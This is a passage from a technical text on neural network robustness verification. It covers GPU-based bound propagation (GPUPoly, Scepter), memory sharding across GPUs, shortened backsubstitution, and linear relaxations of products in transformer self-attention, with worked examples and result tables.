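Stable neurons reduce the number of rows and columns in the matrix. A neuron whose pre-activation has a known sign needs no backward pass, so its row can be omitted. If 10% of the 65,536 neurons are unstable, this reduces the matrix from 17.2 GB to 1.7 GB. A neuron in an earlier layer that always outputs zero contributes nothing to any expression, so its column can be omitted too.

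### GPUPoly

GPUPoly (Müller et al., 2021) runs DeepPoly on a GPU; earlier versions ran on CPUs. To save memory and time, it stores coefficients only for the window of earlier neurons that each neuron depends on, and it drops the rows of neurons whose sign is already settled. Full CROWN already had a GPU version with the same precision, but it ran out of memory on most of the networks Müller et al. tested, because standard GPU libraries don't exploit the zeros in the coefficient matrices.

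GPUPoly first propagates intervals through the whole network, which takes little compute and determines the sign of many neurons. It then goes through the layers in order and runs backward passes only for neurons whose sign is still undetermined. After computing new ranges for a layer, it updates the intervals of later layers, which may determine the sign of more neurons before it reaches them.

A backward pass can also stop early. At any layer, GPUPoly can compute a provisional range for the neuron it is bounding by substituting the known ranges of that layer's neurons into the current expression. If the provisional range lies entirely on one side of zero, GPUPoly removes the neuron's row from the matrix and continues with the others. Müller and colleagues state that this gives the same result as the original algorithm. A narrower range would not change the line used for a stable ReLU.

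In the small network, for example, intervals put s₂ between 0 and 32, and backsubstitution narrows this to between 0 and 24.29. But the interval range already proves that s₂ is never negative, so t₂ = s₂ in both cases and the final bounds on y remain −42 and 24.29. The verifier can therefore skip the backsubstitution pass for s₂, but not the one for s₁, whose range from −36 to 28 contains zero.

For convolutional layers, GPUPoly works out the window that each neuron depends on, which Müller and colleagues call its *dependence set*. It packs the coefficients of that window into a small dense matrix, which GPUs can multiply efficiently. In residual networks, where a shortcut adds an earlier layer's output to a later one's, GPUPoly follows both branches separately and adds the coefficients where the branches meet. If the matrix is still too large, GPUPoly processes its rows in chunks, which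 doesn't change the bounds because the rows don't depend on each other.

GPUPoly uses extra memory to account for rounding errors. Computers round after every operation, so the result of a sum can depend on its order. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2⁻²⁴ + 1 rounds to 1, and subtracting 1 then gives 0, but starting with 1 − 1 and adding 2⁻²⁴ gives 2⁻²⁴. A proof that ignores rounding may not hold for the network that actually runs. GPUPoly therefore replaces each coefficient with a small interval, rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, and also allows for rounding errors in the network's own computation. This doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations.

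### What GPUPoly could verify

The largest residual network tested was a ResNet34 with 34 layers and 967,000 neurons, which sorts small colour images into ten classes. GPUPoly proved robustness for 229 of the 356 test images that the network classified correctly, allowing each colour value to change by up to 8/255 of its full range. The median time was 34.5 milliseconds.

That speed depends heavily on how the network was trained. The ResNet34 was trained with DiffAI, which makes a network easy to verify by including interval-like bounds in the training objective. Such a network has few unstable neurons, so most backward passes end almost immediately. Müller and colleagues also tested networks trained with PGD, which uses adversarial examples but does nothing to keep the bounds tight. They used the first 1,000 test images in each case.

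| Network | Training | Allowed change | Classified correctly | Proved robust | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 558,000 neurons | PGD | 1/500 | 823 | 648 | 397 s |
| ResNet18, 558,000 neurons | DiffAI | 8/255 | 372 | 268 | 16.9 ms |
| ResNet34, 967,000 neurons | DiffAI | 8/255 | 356 | 229 | 34.5 ms |

The two ResNet18 networks are the same size, but one takes more than 20,000 times as long as the other, even with a much smaller allowed change. The 397 seconds are a better guide to how long backsubstitution takes when the shortcut doesn't help. Serre, Müller and colleagues acknowledge in a poster with the same title as the paper that on PGD-trained networks GPUPoly takes as long as DeepPoly without the shortcut. The fast networks also misclassify almost two thirds of the images.

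Even on the DiffAI networks, the median time does not reflect some slow cases. Early termination works for most images, but those where it fails can take orders of magnitude longer.

GPUPoly's extra precision let it verify far more images on networks that had not been trained for verification. On the two PGD-trained residual networks, it verified 1,299 images, while CROWN-IBP, which uses interval ranges, verified none. On a normally trained digit classifier with six layers of 500 neurons, GPUPoly verified 7,291 images and CROWN-IBP again verified none, with median times of 9 and 0.13 milliseconds respectively. On the ResNet34, CROWN-IBP verified 126 images.

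Moving from CPU to GPU also sped up verification where early termination helped less. On a normally trained convolutional network with 88,000 neurons, DeepPoly took 271 seconds per image on a CPU, while GPUPoly took 0.27 seconds with the same precision.

### Sharing the weights between GPUs

GPUPoly's chunking reduces the memory needed for the coefficient matrix, but the network's weights also take up memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, adapted a method for training large models to auto_LiRPA. Each GPU permanently stores only its share of every weight matrix. Just before the computation reaches a layer, the GPUs exchange their shares so that each holds the full matrix. They delete the full matrix right after the multiplication.

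Every GPU still performs the same operations in the same order, so the bounds don't change at all. In eight test cases they were identical to the last bit. On two GPUs, peak memory fell by 34 to 39% on wide fully connected networks:

| Network | Peak on one GPU | Peak per GPU with shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 4,096 neurons | 3.8 GB | 2.5 GB |
| 4 layers of 8,192 neurons | 14.8 GB | 9.8 GB |
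| 8 layers of 4,096 neurons | 16.7 GB | 10.2 GB |

At widths of 1,024 or less, the saving was negligible.

A simple model explains why memory doesn't fall by half. Let d be the number of layers, h their width, P the number of GPUs and C the number of coefficient matrices that are in memory at the same time. Measured in stored numbers, the peak is about

(d + C) · h² on one GPU, and (d/P + 1 + C) · h² on each of P GPUs.

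The 1 stands for the weight matrix currently in use. The method never divides the C coefficient matrices, which limits how far memory use can fall. With d = 4 and C = 4, two GPUs save 12.5%, and adding more can't raise the savings above 37.5%. In the four-layer measurements, two GPUs saved more than the model predicts. Vorobyov and Ilyushin suspect that the single-GPU run has overheads that the model leaves out. They didn't test more than two GPUs.

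They also tried dividing the coefficient matrices, which halved peak memory on a very wide network, from 26.8 to 13.5 GB. However, their version uses intervals for some of the hidden ranges. The resulting bounds were still valid, but on the deepest network tested they were off by up to 792.

### The memory for tunable slopes

In branch and bound, the verifier bounds large batches of subproblems at once. The subproblems share the network's weights, so the verifier stores these only once. This barely reduces memory use, because α-CROWN tunes a separate set of lower ReLU slopes for each subproblem and each property, and has to store every set.

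On a digit classifier with about 1.5 MB of weights, Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the slopes took up about 1.5 GB. When they increased the batch from 512 to 4,096 subproblems, peak memory rose from 212 MB to 1,537 MB. Dividing the weights between two GPUs increased it by 4 MB, because exchanging them also takes memory. On a larger residual network, the slopes needed more than 4 GB and the weights about 95 MB, even though the verifier proved the property without branching. They conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes between GPUs.

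Tuning the hidden ranges as well takes more memory, because each hidden neuron then gets its own backward pass with its own slopes for all the ReLUs before it. Between two layers of 65,536 neurons, this would mean one slope for every pair of neurons, or another 17.2 GB, if all the neurons are unstable. According to auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options*, the library tunes only the last layer's bounds by default. It also has a setting that makes all neurons in a layer share one set of slopes, which saves memory on very large models but makes the bounds slightly looser.

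### Preparing the computation once per architecture

Storing coefficients compactly adds work, because before each product the program has to determine which blocks to multiply and what form the result will take. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, noticed that most of this work doesn't depend on the weights or the input region. For example, a backward pass through two convolutions with filters of width three gives a result with windows of width five, whatever the weights are. Existing programs still repeat this work in every run. The CPU does it between the GPU's multiplications, often leaving the GPU idle.

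The Scepter system does this work once for each architecture. It runs the whole analysis without numerical values, records the shape of every intermediate matrix, and writes a program containing only the numerical steps. The same program then works for other weights and input regions.

Backsubstitution normally uses the nonzero coefficients to choose which neurons to replace next, but at this stage the coefficients are unknown. Scepter instead replaces every neuron that the network's connections could bring into the expression. Replacing those with coefficient zero changes nothing, and Singh and colleagues prove that the bounds are the same as before in exact arithmetic. The number of layers to go through is also the same, so the savings come from better use of the GPU and not from an algorithm that does less computation.

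They tested eight kinds of analysis on 44 networks, using a GPU with 80 GB of memory and limiting each run to 1,000 seconds. For DeepPoly, the GPU baselines were auto_LiRPA, GPUPoly, IVAN (a verifier that reuses earlier proofs) and Neuton, the system Scepter builds on. The averages below are geometric means over the networks that both systems completed.

| Baseline for DeepPoly | Scepter is faster by | Scepter's peak memory is lower by |
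|---|---|---|
| auto_LiRPA | 5.7× | 1.4× |
| GPUPoly | 6.6× | Not compared |
| IVAN | 22.3× | 11.2× |
| Neuton | 30.7× | 3.1× |

Singh and colleagues left GPUPoly out of the memory comparison because it handles one input at a time, whereas the other systems work on batches. They found that Scepter was 3.7 to 8 times as fast as Luna on other analyses. On CPUs, Scepter ran DeepPoly 87 times as fast as ERAN, the older DeepPoly implementation.

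Small networks account for much of Scepter's average speedup over auto_LiRPA. Scepter was 8.5 times as fast on networks with fewer than 10,000 neurons, but only about twice as fast on those with 100,000 to a million. This fits the idea that Scepter mainly removes waiting time, since multiplications take up more of the run on large networks. Scepter cut the GPU's idle time by a factor of 14 compared with auto_LiRPA and 128 compared with Neuton.

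Scepter also completed DeepPoly on two networks that no baseline completed, a ResNet50 with 2.94 million neurons and a VGG-16 with 13.6 million. The largest network any baseline completed with DeepPoly was a ResNet34 with about 968,000 neurons. The verifier α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on the ResNet50 and out of time on the VGG-16. To fit these networks into memory, Scepter processes groups of neurons one after another and frees the large matrices between groups, much like GPUPoly's chunks.

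Scepter's lead is smaller when the baselines can skip stable neurons. Singh and colleagues list this as a separate analysis, BoxPoly, which uses intervals to find the stable neurons and backsubstitution for the rest. With BoxPoly, GPUPoly also completed the ResNet50, but Scepter was 6.7 times as fast. The VGG-16 was the only network that none of the baselines could complete.

Preparing the program in advance helps most when a verifier analyses the same network many times. Singh and colleagues tested this with input splitting, which divides the input region into smaller ones and bounds each separately. They ran the same procedure with Scepter and with auto_LiRPA on 80 stability properties of a neural controller for a quadrotor drone. With Scepter, it proved all 80 within 19 seconds each and processed a median of 6.27 million regions per second. With auto_LiRPA, it solved 12 within the 25-second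 limit. The extra speed made little difference on a second set of 36 control-system problems, where the procedure solved 33 with Scepter and 32 with auto_LiRPA.

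## Shortened backsubstitution in ReLU networks

GPUPoly and Scepter speed up full backsubstitution without changing its bounds. Other shortcuts can save more work but may loosen the bounds. A verifier can compute the ranges of hidden neurons with a method that needs less computation, then run a single full backward pass for the output only. It can also run a pass for every layer but stop it partway and substitute the stored ranges of the neurons it has reached. GPUPoly also stops some passes early, but only when a neuron's sign is already certain, so it loses no precision.

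### Stopping partway on the small network

If the small network uses flat lower lines and takes its stored ranges from intervals, s₁ lies between −36 and 28, s₂ between 0 and 32, h₁ between 0 and 7, and h₂ between 0 and 18. The backward pass on y can stop at the second hidden layer, go one layer further back, or continue to the input.

| Stop at | Lower function of y | Upper function of y | Range of y |
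|---|---|---|---|
| s₁, s₂ | −0.875s₁ + s₂ − 31.5 | s₂ | −56 to 32 |
| h₁, h₂ | −1.5h₁ + 2.75h₂ − 31.5 | 2h₁ + h₂ | −42 to 32 |
| x₁, x₂ | −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.875 | 0.405x₁ + 3.738x₂ + 12.262 | −42 to 24.29 |

Stopping backsubstitution at the second hidden layer gives the same range as plain interval arithmetic. The lower bound combines s₁ = 28 with s₂ = 0, but s₁ = 28 requires h₁ = 7, which makes s₂ at least 14. Going back one more layer combines both paths from h₁ into a single coefficient and raises the lower bound by 14, so that it matches the bound from the full pass.

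The upper bound doesn't improve until the pass reaches the input. No input gives both h₁ = 7 and h₂ = 18, but an expression in h₁ and h₂ doesn't show that. In general, stopping at a layer treats its neurons as independent, so the loss of precision depends on whether the bound relies on a combination of values that no single input produces.

The bounds on y also depend on where the stored ranges come from. If the verifier has already run a backward pass for s₂, the stored upper bound on s₂ is 24.29. Stopping the pass on y at the second hidden layer then gives a range of −56 to 24.29, while going one layer further back gives −42 to 32. Every stopping point gives valid bounds, so the verifier can keep the tighter bound on each side and get −42 to 24.29 without continuing the pass to the input.

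With CROWN's usual rule, which lets the lower line of h₂ fall to −10, a shorter pass can give a tighter lower bound than the full one. Stopping at h₁ and h₂ does not use this line and gives a lower bound of −42. Replacing h₂ by its line and then inserting the range of z₂ gives −69.5, and continuing to the input gives −66.

### How the looseness spreads

If y were a hidden neuron followed by another ReLU, its range [l, u] would determine how far the upper line for that ReLU lies above the function. The gap is largest at zero, where it equals −ul/(u − l). It would be 20.4 if backsubstitution stopped at the second hidden layer, 18.2 if it stopped one layer further back, and 15.4 after a full pass, compared with 12 for the exact range. Later layers multiply the gap by their weights, which widens the ranges of their neurons.

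Even without ReLUs, intervals become looser with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of a layer that turns x₁ and x₂ into x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1. Adding the two outputs gives 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but intervals give −4 to 4. If a network repeats this layer ten times, its outputs are 32x₁ and 32x₂. The intervals double in width at every layer, reaching −1,024 to 1,024, 32 times too wide.

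In this network, two layers together multiply each value by 2, so a backward pass that covers two layers and then inserts stored ranges gives exact ranges throughout. Real networks are rarely so regular, but the example shows how a short pass can recover most of the precision that intervals lose.

The errors matter even in shallow networks. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) describes a two-layer network whose output must stay below zero. Its true maximum is −0.3, but propagating intervals layer by layer gives an upper bound of 0.6, so the proof fails.

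### How far back to go

Suppose each pass goes back at most p layers in a network with L fully connected layers of equal width. The lower bounds then take

pL − p(p + 1)/2

matrix products instead of L(L − 1)/2. With 100 layers and p = 3, that is 294 instead of 4,950. The work now grows in proportion to depth instead of its square.

In convolutional networks, stopping early also saves memory, because the coefficient matrix grows with every step back.

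*Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* tests this kind of stopping on 32 image classifiers trained normally, with PGD or with DiffAI. It uses Neuton, which turns short descriptions of bounding methods into programs. At p = 0 the method is plain interval propagation, and at full depth it is DeepPoly. As p increased, precision generally kept improving on normally trained networks, but on PGD-trained networks it improved at first and then levelled off.

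This pattern isn't reliable enough for choosing p in advance. Across all 32 networks, the depth at which precision stopped improving ranged from zero to the full depth, and the training method did not predict it. Where precision levelled off early, stopping there made the analysis up to 139 times as fast without losing precision. But a user has to try several values of p to find the right one, which takes up part of the time saved unless the same network needs many proofs.

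### Cheap hidden ranges and one full pass

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced CROWN-IBP in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. Its single backward pass still sums coefficients across paths, so all the extra looseness relative to full CROWN comes from the linear relaxations of the ReLUs, which it computes from interval bounds.

On the small network, CROWN-IBP gives −42 to 24.29, the same as full backsubstitution, because the interval range of s₁ is no wider than its linear one and s₂ is stable in both cases. The two methods differ if 28 is subtracted from s₂ before its ReLU. The interval range then becomes −28 to 4, so CROWN-IBP treats the neuron as unstable and gets an upper bound of 3.04 on y. The range from linear functions ends at −3.71, which proves that the ReLU always outputs zero, so the upper bound on y is zero, which is exact.

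Forward-plus-backward mode computes these better hidden ranges by forward linear propagation and also finishes with one backward pass. Its hidden ranges can't be wider than those of CROWN-IBP when both use fixed flat lines, but CROWN's rule doesn't guarantee this because a narrower range can result in a worse slope, as the earlier comparison showed.

Zhang and colleagues designed CROWN-IBP for certified training, which computes an upper bound on the worst loss in the region around each image and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The program has to recompute bounds for every batch of images. Interval bounds are fast enough for this, but early in training they are so loose that the process can become unstable.

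Zhang and colleagues therefore use a weighted average of two lower bounds on each margin:

(1 − β) · interval bound + β · CROWN-IBP bound, with β between 0 and 1.

Both bounds are valid, so their average is valid too. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, CROWN-IBP training reduced the verified error (the share of test images without a robustness proof) from 8.55% for interval training to 7.02%. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, it reduced the error from 55.88% to 46.03%. On a small four-layer network, an older training method based on linear relaxations took eight times as long as CROWN-IBP and used four times as much memory.

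### Networks trained for tight intervals

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes interval propagation as the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods. It writes an interval as a centre and a radius, which makes the effect of training easier to see. A layer with weights W turns a radius r into |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.

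For two layers without a ReLU in between, interval arithmetic gives a radius of |W₂||W₁|r, while the exact radius is |W₂W₁|r. The two are equal if all paths from an input to an output have the same sign. In the small network, if we ignore the ReLUs, x₁ reaches s₂ with coefficient 4 through z₁ and −3 through z₂. The exact coefficient is 1, but interval arithmetic adds the absolute values and gives 7. For x₂ the coefficients are 2 and 4, so both methods give 6.

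Interval training penalises the larger radius, so it favours smaller weights that rarely cancel in this way and neurons that stay on one side of zero. A backward pass gains its precision from cancellation, and these networks have little of it, so inserting intervals into a shortened pass loses less precision on them.

Full CROWN can even do worse than interval bound propagation on networks trained with interval bounds. Zhang and colleagues trained four-layer convolutional networks this way and verified them with several methods. The table gives the verified error, so lower is better.

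| Images | Allowed change | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 8.90% | 7.05% | 5.83% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.2 | 45.37% | 24.17% | 7.37% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 97.77% | 65.26% | 10.68% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.4 | 99.98% | 99.57% | 16.76% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 62.94% | 60.83% | 58.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.44% | 82.68% | 73.34% |

(The Fast-Lin column comes from the convex adversarial polytope, an equivalent method.)

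*Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) attributes CROWN's poor results to its adaptive choice of lower lines, the same rule that gave −66 on the small network when intervals gave −56. The table is therefore stronger evidence against this choice of slopes than against backward passes. Still, on an interval-trained network, interval propagation is both more precise and less computationally demanding than CROWN with its default rule.

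### SkipPoly and ZID

The Neuton tests also include two new methods that save work in different ways. Ordinary backsubstitution handles a ReLU and the weighted sum before it in two steps. SkipPoly merges these steps by writing the ReLU's line directly in terms of the layer before the sum, so it still goes all the way to the input but takes half as many steps.

SkipPoly matched DeepPoly's precision on all 32 networks, as expected from the algebra. The weighted sum is exact, so its lower and upper functions are the same, and merging the two steps leaves the final coefficients unchanged. SkipPoly was at least as fast as DeepPoly on 16 of the networks.

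In separate timings with ten images per batch, SkipPoly was faster on 17 of the 18 fully connected networks but slower on 11 of the 14 convolutional and residual ones, and on one of those it exceeded the 200-second limit. The slowdowns likely occur because the merged steps can't use the compact storage for shared filters.

ZID gives up precision in the hidden layers. It uses DeepZ up to layer 4, then intervals, and a full DeepPoly pass for the last layer. DeepZ is a forward method based on zonotopes, which track how neurons vary together by describing them with shared noise terms. ZID resembles CROWN-IBP, but with tighter ranges near the input. It was more precise than plain intervals on 22 of the 32 networks, faster than DeepPoly on all 32 and faster than DeepZ on 28, but in the separate timings it failed to complete the one residual network.

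A third method, ReuseCert, stores the linear functions from earlier passes and inserts them when it bounds later layers. This is similar to forward linear propagation, because the method must choose between a stored lower and a stored upper function before adding up the paths. ReuseCert was faster than DeepPoly on 24 networks.

| Method | Hidden ranges | Output | Mean precision | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
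| Intervals | Intervals | Intervals | 23% | 0.07 s |
| ZID | Zonotopes, then intervals | Full backward pass | 51% | 0.59 s |
| ReuseCert | Stored linear functions | Stored linear functions | 53% | 1.57 s |
| DeepPoly | Full backward passes | Full backward pass | 74% | 2.75 s |

Precision in such comparisons usually means the share of inputs that a method verifies. The times are geometric means for batches of ten and exclude ZID's failed run. ZID has nearly the same average precision as ReuseCert in well under half the time, so good ranges in the first few layers and one full pass at the end seem a better use of computation than reusing linear functions everywhere.

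The precision figures should carry over to other programs more easily than the running times, which come from Neuton on a CPU. When Singh and colleagues ran the same eight analyses with Scepter on a GPU, the speedup over Neuton ranged from 11.9 to 44.4 times across them. Variation that large could change which of two similar methods is faster.

### Dividing the matrices between GPUs

A lack of memory can also force a verifier to compute hidden ranges with a less demanding method. Vorobyov and Ilyushin met this problem in June 2026 when they used *tensor parallelism*, which divides the coefficient matrices as well as the weights across GPUs.

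The method works on pairs of layers. Each of the two GPUs takes half of the neurons between the two layers, along with the weights that lead into and out of them. Each GPU multiplies its own half, and the GPUs then add their partial results, so they exchange data only once per pair. This nearly halved peak memory on a very wide network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. The saving is slightly less than half because the input and some buffers remain on both GPUs.

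CROWN needs the ranges of the hidden neurons inside each pair, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin call a *sharded zone*. Computing these ranges with backward passes would require more exchanges between the GPUs and reduce the memory saving, so their program uses intervals instead. They measured how much the resulting bounds differed from those of ordinary CROWN on three digit classifiers from the verification competition, with ε = 0.02.

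| Network | Sharded zones | Largest change in a lower bound | Largest change in an upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 256 neurons | 1 | 0.00000006 | 0.00000006 |
| 4 layers of 256 neurons | 2 | 5.64 | 3.98 |
| 6 layers of 256 neurons | 3 | 792 | 750 |

With one zone, the differences are only rounding errors. Intervals lose no precision in a zone that starts at the input, because the first hidden layer is a linear function of the input and its interval ranges are exact. The same should hold for the very wide network in the memory test. In deeper networks, the later zones start from ranges that are already too wide, and the third zone increased the error more than a hundredfold.

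Vorobyov and Ilyushin didn't measure memory and precision on the same network, so their results don't show how much precision a deep and very wide network would lose if its memory use were halved. They suggest that backward passes across the zone boundaries, with carefully timed exchanges, could recover most of the lost precision. They didn't do this because dividing only the weights already gives exact CROWN bounds.

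## Bounding a product of two uncertain quantities

The networks so far needed relaxations only for ReLUs. Self-attention also multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, all of which vary with the input. For a 32-word sentence, a layer with four attention heads and 64 coordinates per head contains 524,288 such products, and a verifier has to enclose each of them between two planes.

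### Four planes from the sides of a rectangle

Let the factors be a, between l₁ and u₁, and b, between l₂ and u₂. The pair (a, b) then lies in a rectangle, and its distances to the four sides are a − l₁, u₁ − a, b − l₂ and u₂ − b. None of these is ever negative, so multiplying a distance for a by a distance for b gives a number that is at least zero. There are four ways to do this, and expanding each product gives one *product plane*:

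| Product of distances | Resulting bound |
|---|---|
| (a − l₁)(b − l₂) ≥ 0 | ab ≥ l₂a + l₁b − l₁l₂ |
| (u₁ − a)(u₂ − b) ≥ 0 | ab ≥ u₂a + u₁b − u₁u₂ |
| (a − l₁)(u₂ − b) ≥ 0 | ab ≤ u₂a + l₁b − l₁u₂ |
| (u₁ − a)(b − l₂) ≥ 0 | ab ≤ l₂a + u₁b − u₁l₂ |

Two planes lie below the product and two above. Each plane touches the product along two sides of the rectangle, where one of the distances is zero.

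The 2020 transformer verifier by Shi and colleagues bounds the product ab from below with the plane l₂a + l₁b − l₁l₂ and from above with the plane u₂a + l₁b − l₁u₂. Computing them takes a few multiplications per product. An earlier method for recurrent networks searched for its planes by gradient descent, which would take too long for the many products in a transformer.

Softmax also needs a division, and quotients are harder to bound than products. A product is linear in each factor, so a plane that is valid at the rectangle's four corners is valid everywhere on it. The quotient a/b curves as b changes, so a plane can be valid at every corner and still cross the quotient between them. Shi and colleagues therefore enclose 1/b between two lines and then use the product planes for a · (1/b). This requires a positive lower bound on b, which is a sum of exponentials. They bound each exponential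 from below by a tangent. If the score is at least l, the tangent at d is positive throughout only if d is less than l + 1, so they choose d below that limit.

### The smallest mean gap

Shi and colleagues prove that no plane below the product has a smaller average distance to it over the rectangle. There is a short way to see this. A plane's average over a rectangle equals its value at the centre, which is also the average of its values at two opposite corners. Any plane below ab is at most l₁u₂ at the corner (l₁, u₂) and at most u₁l₂ at the corner (u₁, l₂). Its average is therefore at most

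(l₁u₂ + u₁l₂)/2.

Both lower planes in the table reach this limit, because both touch the product at these two corners. If w₁ and w₂ are half the widths of the two ranges, the mean gap is w₁w₂. For the plane l₂a + l₁b − l₁l₂, the gap is zero where a = l₁ or b = l₂ and grows to 4w₁w₂ at the corner (u₁, u₂). The other lower plane has its largest gap at (l₁, l₂). The upper planes have the same mean gap, by the same argument with the other two corners.

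The mean gap gives every point of the rectangle the same weight. But a robustness proof needs a tight bound at the input where the true margin is smallest, as Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*. A plane with the smallest mean gap can be loose there. The two factors may also depend on each other, so that the network reaches only a small part of the rectangle.

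### One product under three methods

A small example shows both problems. Let the input x lie between −1 and 1, and let

r = ReLU(x), f = (r + 1)r − 2r.

The ReLU output r lies between 0 and 1. Since f equals r² − r, its true range is −0.25 to 0, with the minimum at r = 0.5. The verifier's linear relaxation bounds r below by 0 and above by 0.5x + 0.5.

The factors of the product are a = r + 1, between 1 and 2, and b = r, between 0 and 1. Inserting these ranges into Shi and colleagues' formulas gives the lower plane b and the upper plane a + b − 1. Written in terms of r, they are

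r ≤ (r + 1)r ≤ 2r.

Interval arithmetic bounds the product between 1·0 = 0 and 2·1 = 2, and the term 2r between 0 and 2. Subtracting one interval from the other gives −2 to 2 for f.

*Backsubstitution.* The verifier replaces the product by its planes but leaves r in place until it has added up all the coefficients of r:

f ≥ r − 2r = −r

f ≤ 2r − 2r = 0

The upper bound is already exact. In the lower bound, r has a negative coefficient, so we replace it with its upper line and get f ≥ −0.5x − 0.5. The minimum of this bound is −1, at x = 1, and the range is −1 to 0.

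*Stored functions.* Forward propagation replaces r by functions of x before it reaches the product. The stored lower function of r is 0 and the upper one is 0.5x + 0.5. The product planes are the same as before, but now the verifier inserts these functions and stores the result for the product:

0 ≤ (r + 1)r ≤ x + 1.

It then subtracts 2r, which lies between 0 and x + 1. The lower function of f is 0 − (x + 1), with minimum −2, and the upper function is (x + 1) − 0, with maximum 2.

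| Method | Range of f |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −2 to 2 |
| Stored functions | −2 to 2 |
| Backsubstitution | −1 to 0 |
| Exact | −0.25 to 0 |

At x = 1, r is 1, the product is 2 and f is 0. The lower product plane gives 1 for the product instead of 2, so backsubstitution gives a lower bound of −1. Stored functions lower the bound by another 1 because they use r = 0 inside the product and r = 1 in the term −2r. Their upper bound also reaches its extreme at x = 1. The upper product plane is exact there, so the whole error of 2 comes from the lost cancellation between the product and −2r. The same thing happened in the ReLU network, where two paths from one neuron used different values for it.

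Shi and colleagues' rule for ReLUs would replace the flat lower line for r with x, because the range of x extends equally far on both sides of zero. If r keeps its range of 0 to 1, stored functions then give −1 to 2. The lower bound is now as good as the one from backsubstitution, but the upper bound has not changed.

### Tilting the plane

Keeping r in place also makes it useful to choose a different product plane. In the example, the other lower plane from the table is a + 2b − 2, or 3r − 1. Its mean gap over the rectangle is the same, 0.25. So is the mean gap of any weighted average of the two planes,

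(1 − t) · r + t · (3r − 1), with t between 0 and 1,

because the mean gap depends linearly on the plane. At t = 0.5 this gives 2r − 0.5.

| Lower plane for the product | Lower function of f before r is replaced | Backward bound | Stored-function bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | −r | −1 | −2 |
| 2r − 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| 3r − 1 | r − 1 | −1 | −3 |

In the backward pass, the midpoint plane 2r − 0.5 halves the error bound's distance from zero because its 2r term exactly cancels the −2r. With stored functions, this cancellation is lost. The stored lower function of r is zero, so only the plane's constant remains, and the product's lower bound falls from 0 to −0.5. The true product is never negative, so this is worse than the interval bound. A verifier that stores functions should therefore keep the plane r here, while one that backsubstitutes through the product should use the midpoint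 plane.

(The upper planes need no tuning. Both become 2r when a = r + 1 and b = r.)

No other plane can raise the backward lower bound above −0.5. At r = 0.5, the factors are at the centre of the rectangle, (1.5, 0.5). Any plane below the product is at most 1 at the corner (1, 1) and at most 0 at the corner (2, 0), so it is at most 0.5 at the centre, which is midway between them. Subtracting 2r = 1 leaves at most −0.5. The network never reaches those two corners, since its first factor is always the second plus 1, but the planes must be valid on the whole rectangle, so combinations that can't occur still loosen the bound.

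### Tangents and interpolation

Huang and colleagues build two verifiers that choose their planes by optimisation. One interpolates between the planes from the table, with separate weights for the lower and upper bounds of each product. The interpolated planes include every plane with the smallest mean gap. By the corner argument, such a plane must touch the product at two opposite corners, so it can only tilt around the line through them, and the planes from the table are the two ends of that tilt. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) use the same interpolation in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*.

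The other verifier starts from a curved lower bound. Let m₁ and m₂ be the midpoints of the two ranges. The bound is

L(a, b) = ab + (w₂/2w₁)(a − m₁)² + (w₁/2w₂)(b − m₂)² − w₁w₂.

Each squared term adds at most w₁w₂/2, because a is at most w₁ from its midpoint and b is at most w₂ from its own. The last term subtracts w₁w₂, so L is at most ab, with equality at all four corners.

To see why L is convex, measure both factors from their midpoints in units of half a range: s = (a − m₁)/w₁ and v = (b − m₂)/w₂. Then

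L = m₂a + m₁b − m₁m₂ + w₁w₂((s + v)²/2 − 1).

The first part is a plane and the second is a trough-shaped surface, so L is convex. Every tangent plane to L therefore lies below L, and so below ab. The verifier can choose any point of contact in the rectangle and get a valid lower plane. A concave surface above the product gives upper planes in the same way.

Huang and colleagues prove that L has the smallest mean gap of all convex quadratic lower bounds, namely (2/3)w₁w₂, which is a third less than any plane can achieve. The tangents lose this advantage. The tangent at the centre has a mean gap of w₁w₂ and is the same plane as the midpoint interpolation, 2r − 0.5 in the example. Moving the point of contact can tilt the tangent, but this also lowers it. A tangent with the same slopes as the interpolated plane with weight t lies

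(2t − 1)² · w₁w₂/2

below that plane. In the example, the tangent parallel to r is r − 0.125. Near two of the corners, L also has tangents that tilt further than either known plane, but one of the known planes lies on or above them throughout the rectangle. So for every tangent there is an interpolated plane that is at least as close to the product everywhere, which makes interpolation the better choice in principle. It also uses one parameter per plane, whereas a point of contact has two coordinates.

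Both verifiers tune the parameters by gradient descent. To prove robustness, they maximise the lower bound on the margin after a backward pass to the input. To tighten hidden ranges, they minimise the total width of all ranges in a layer. Each parameter passes through a sigmoid function, which keeps it in its permitted range without extra constraints. The interpolation starts very close to Shi and colleagues' planes, and the tangents start at the centre of the rectangle.

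### How much tuning gains

Huang and colleagues tested small transformers with one to three attention layers, four heads and ReLU feed-forward layers. They trained the models to classify sentences as positive or negative on Yelp reviews and on SST, a set of sentences with sentiment labels. From each dataset they drew 20 correctly classified examples and let the embedding of a single word vary, which gave 60 combinations of sentence and position for Yelp and 50 for SST. They found the certified radius for each combination by bisection, running the verifier about 15 times. The baseline used Shi and colleagues' fixed planes.

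The next table gives the average certified radii for ℓ2 perturbations.

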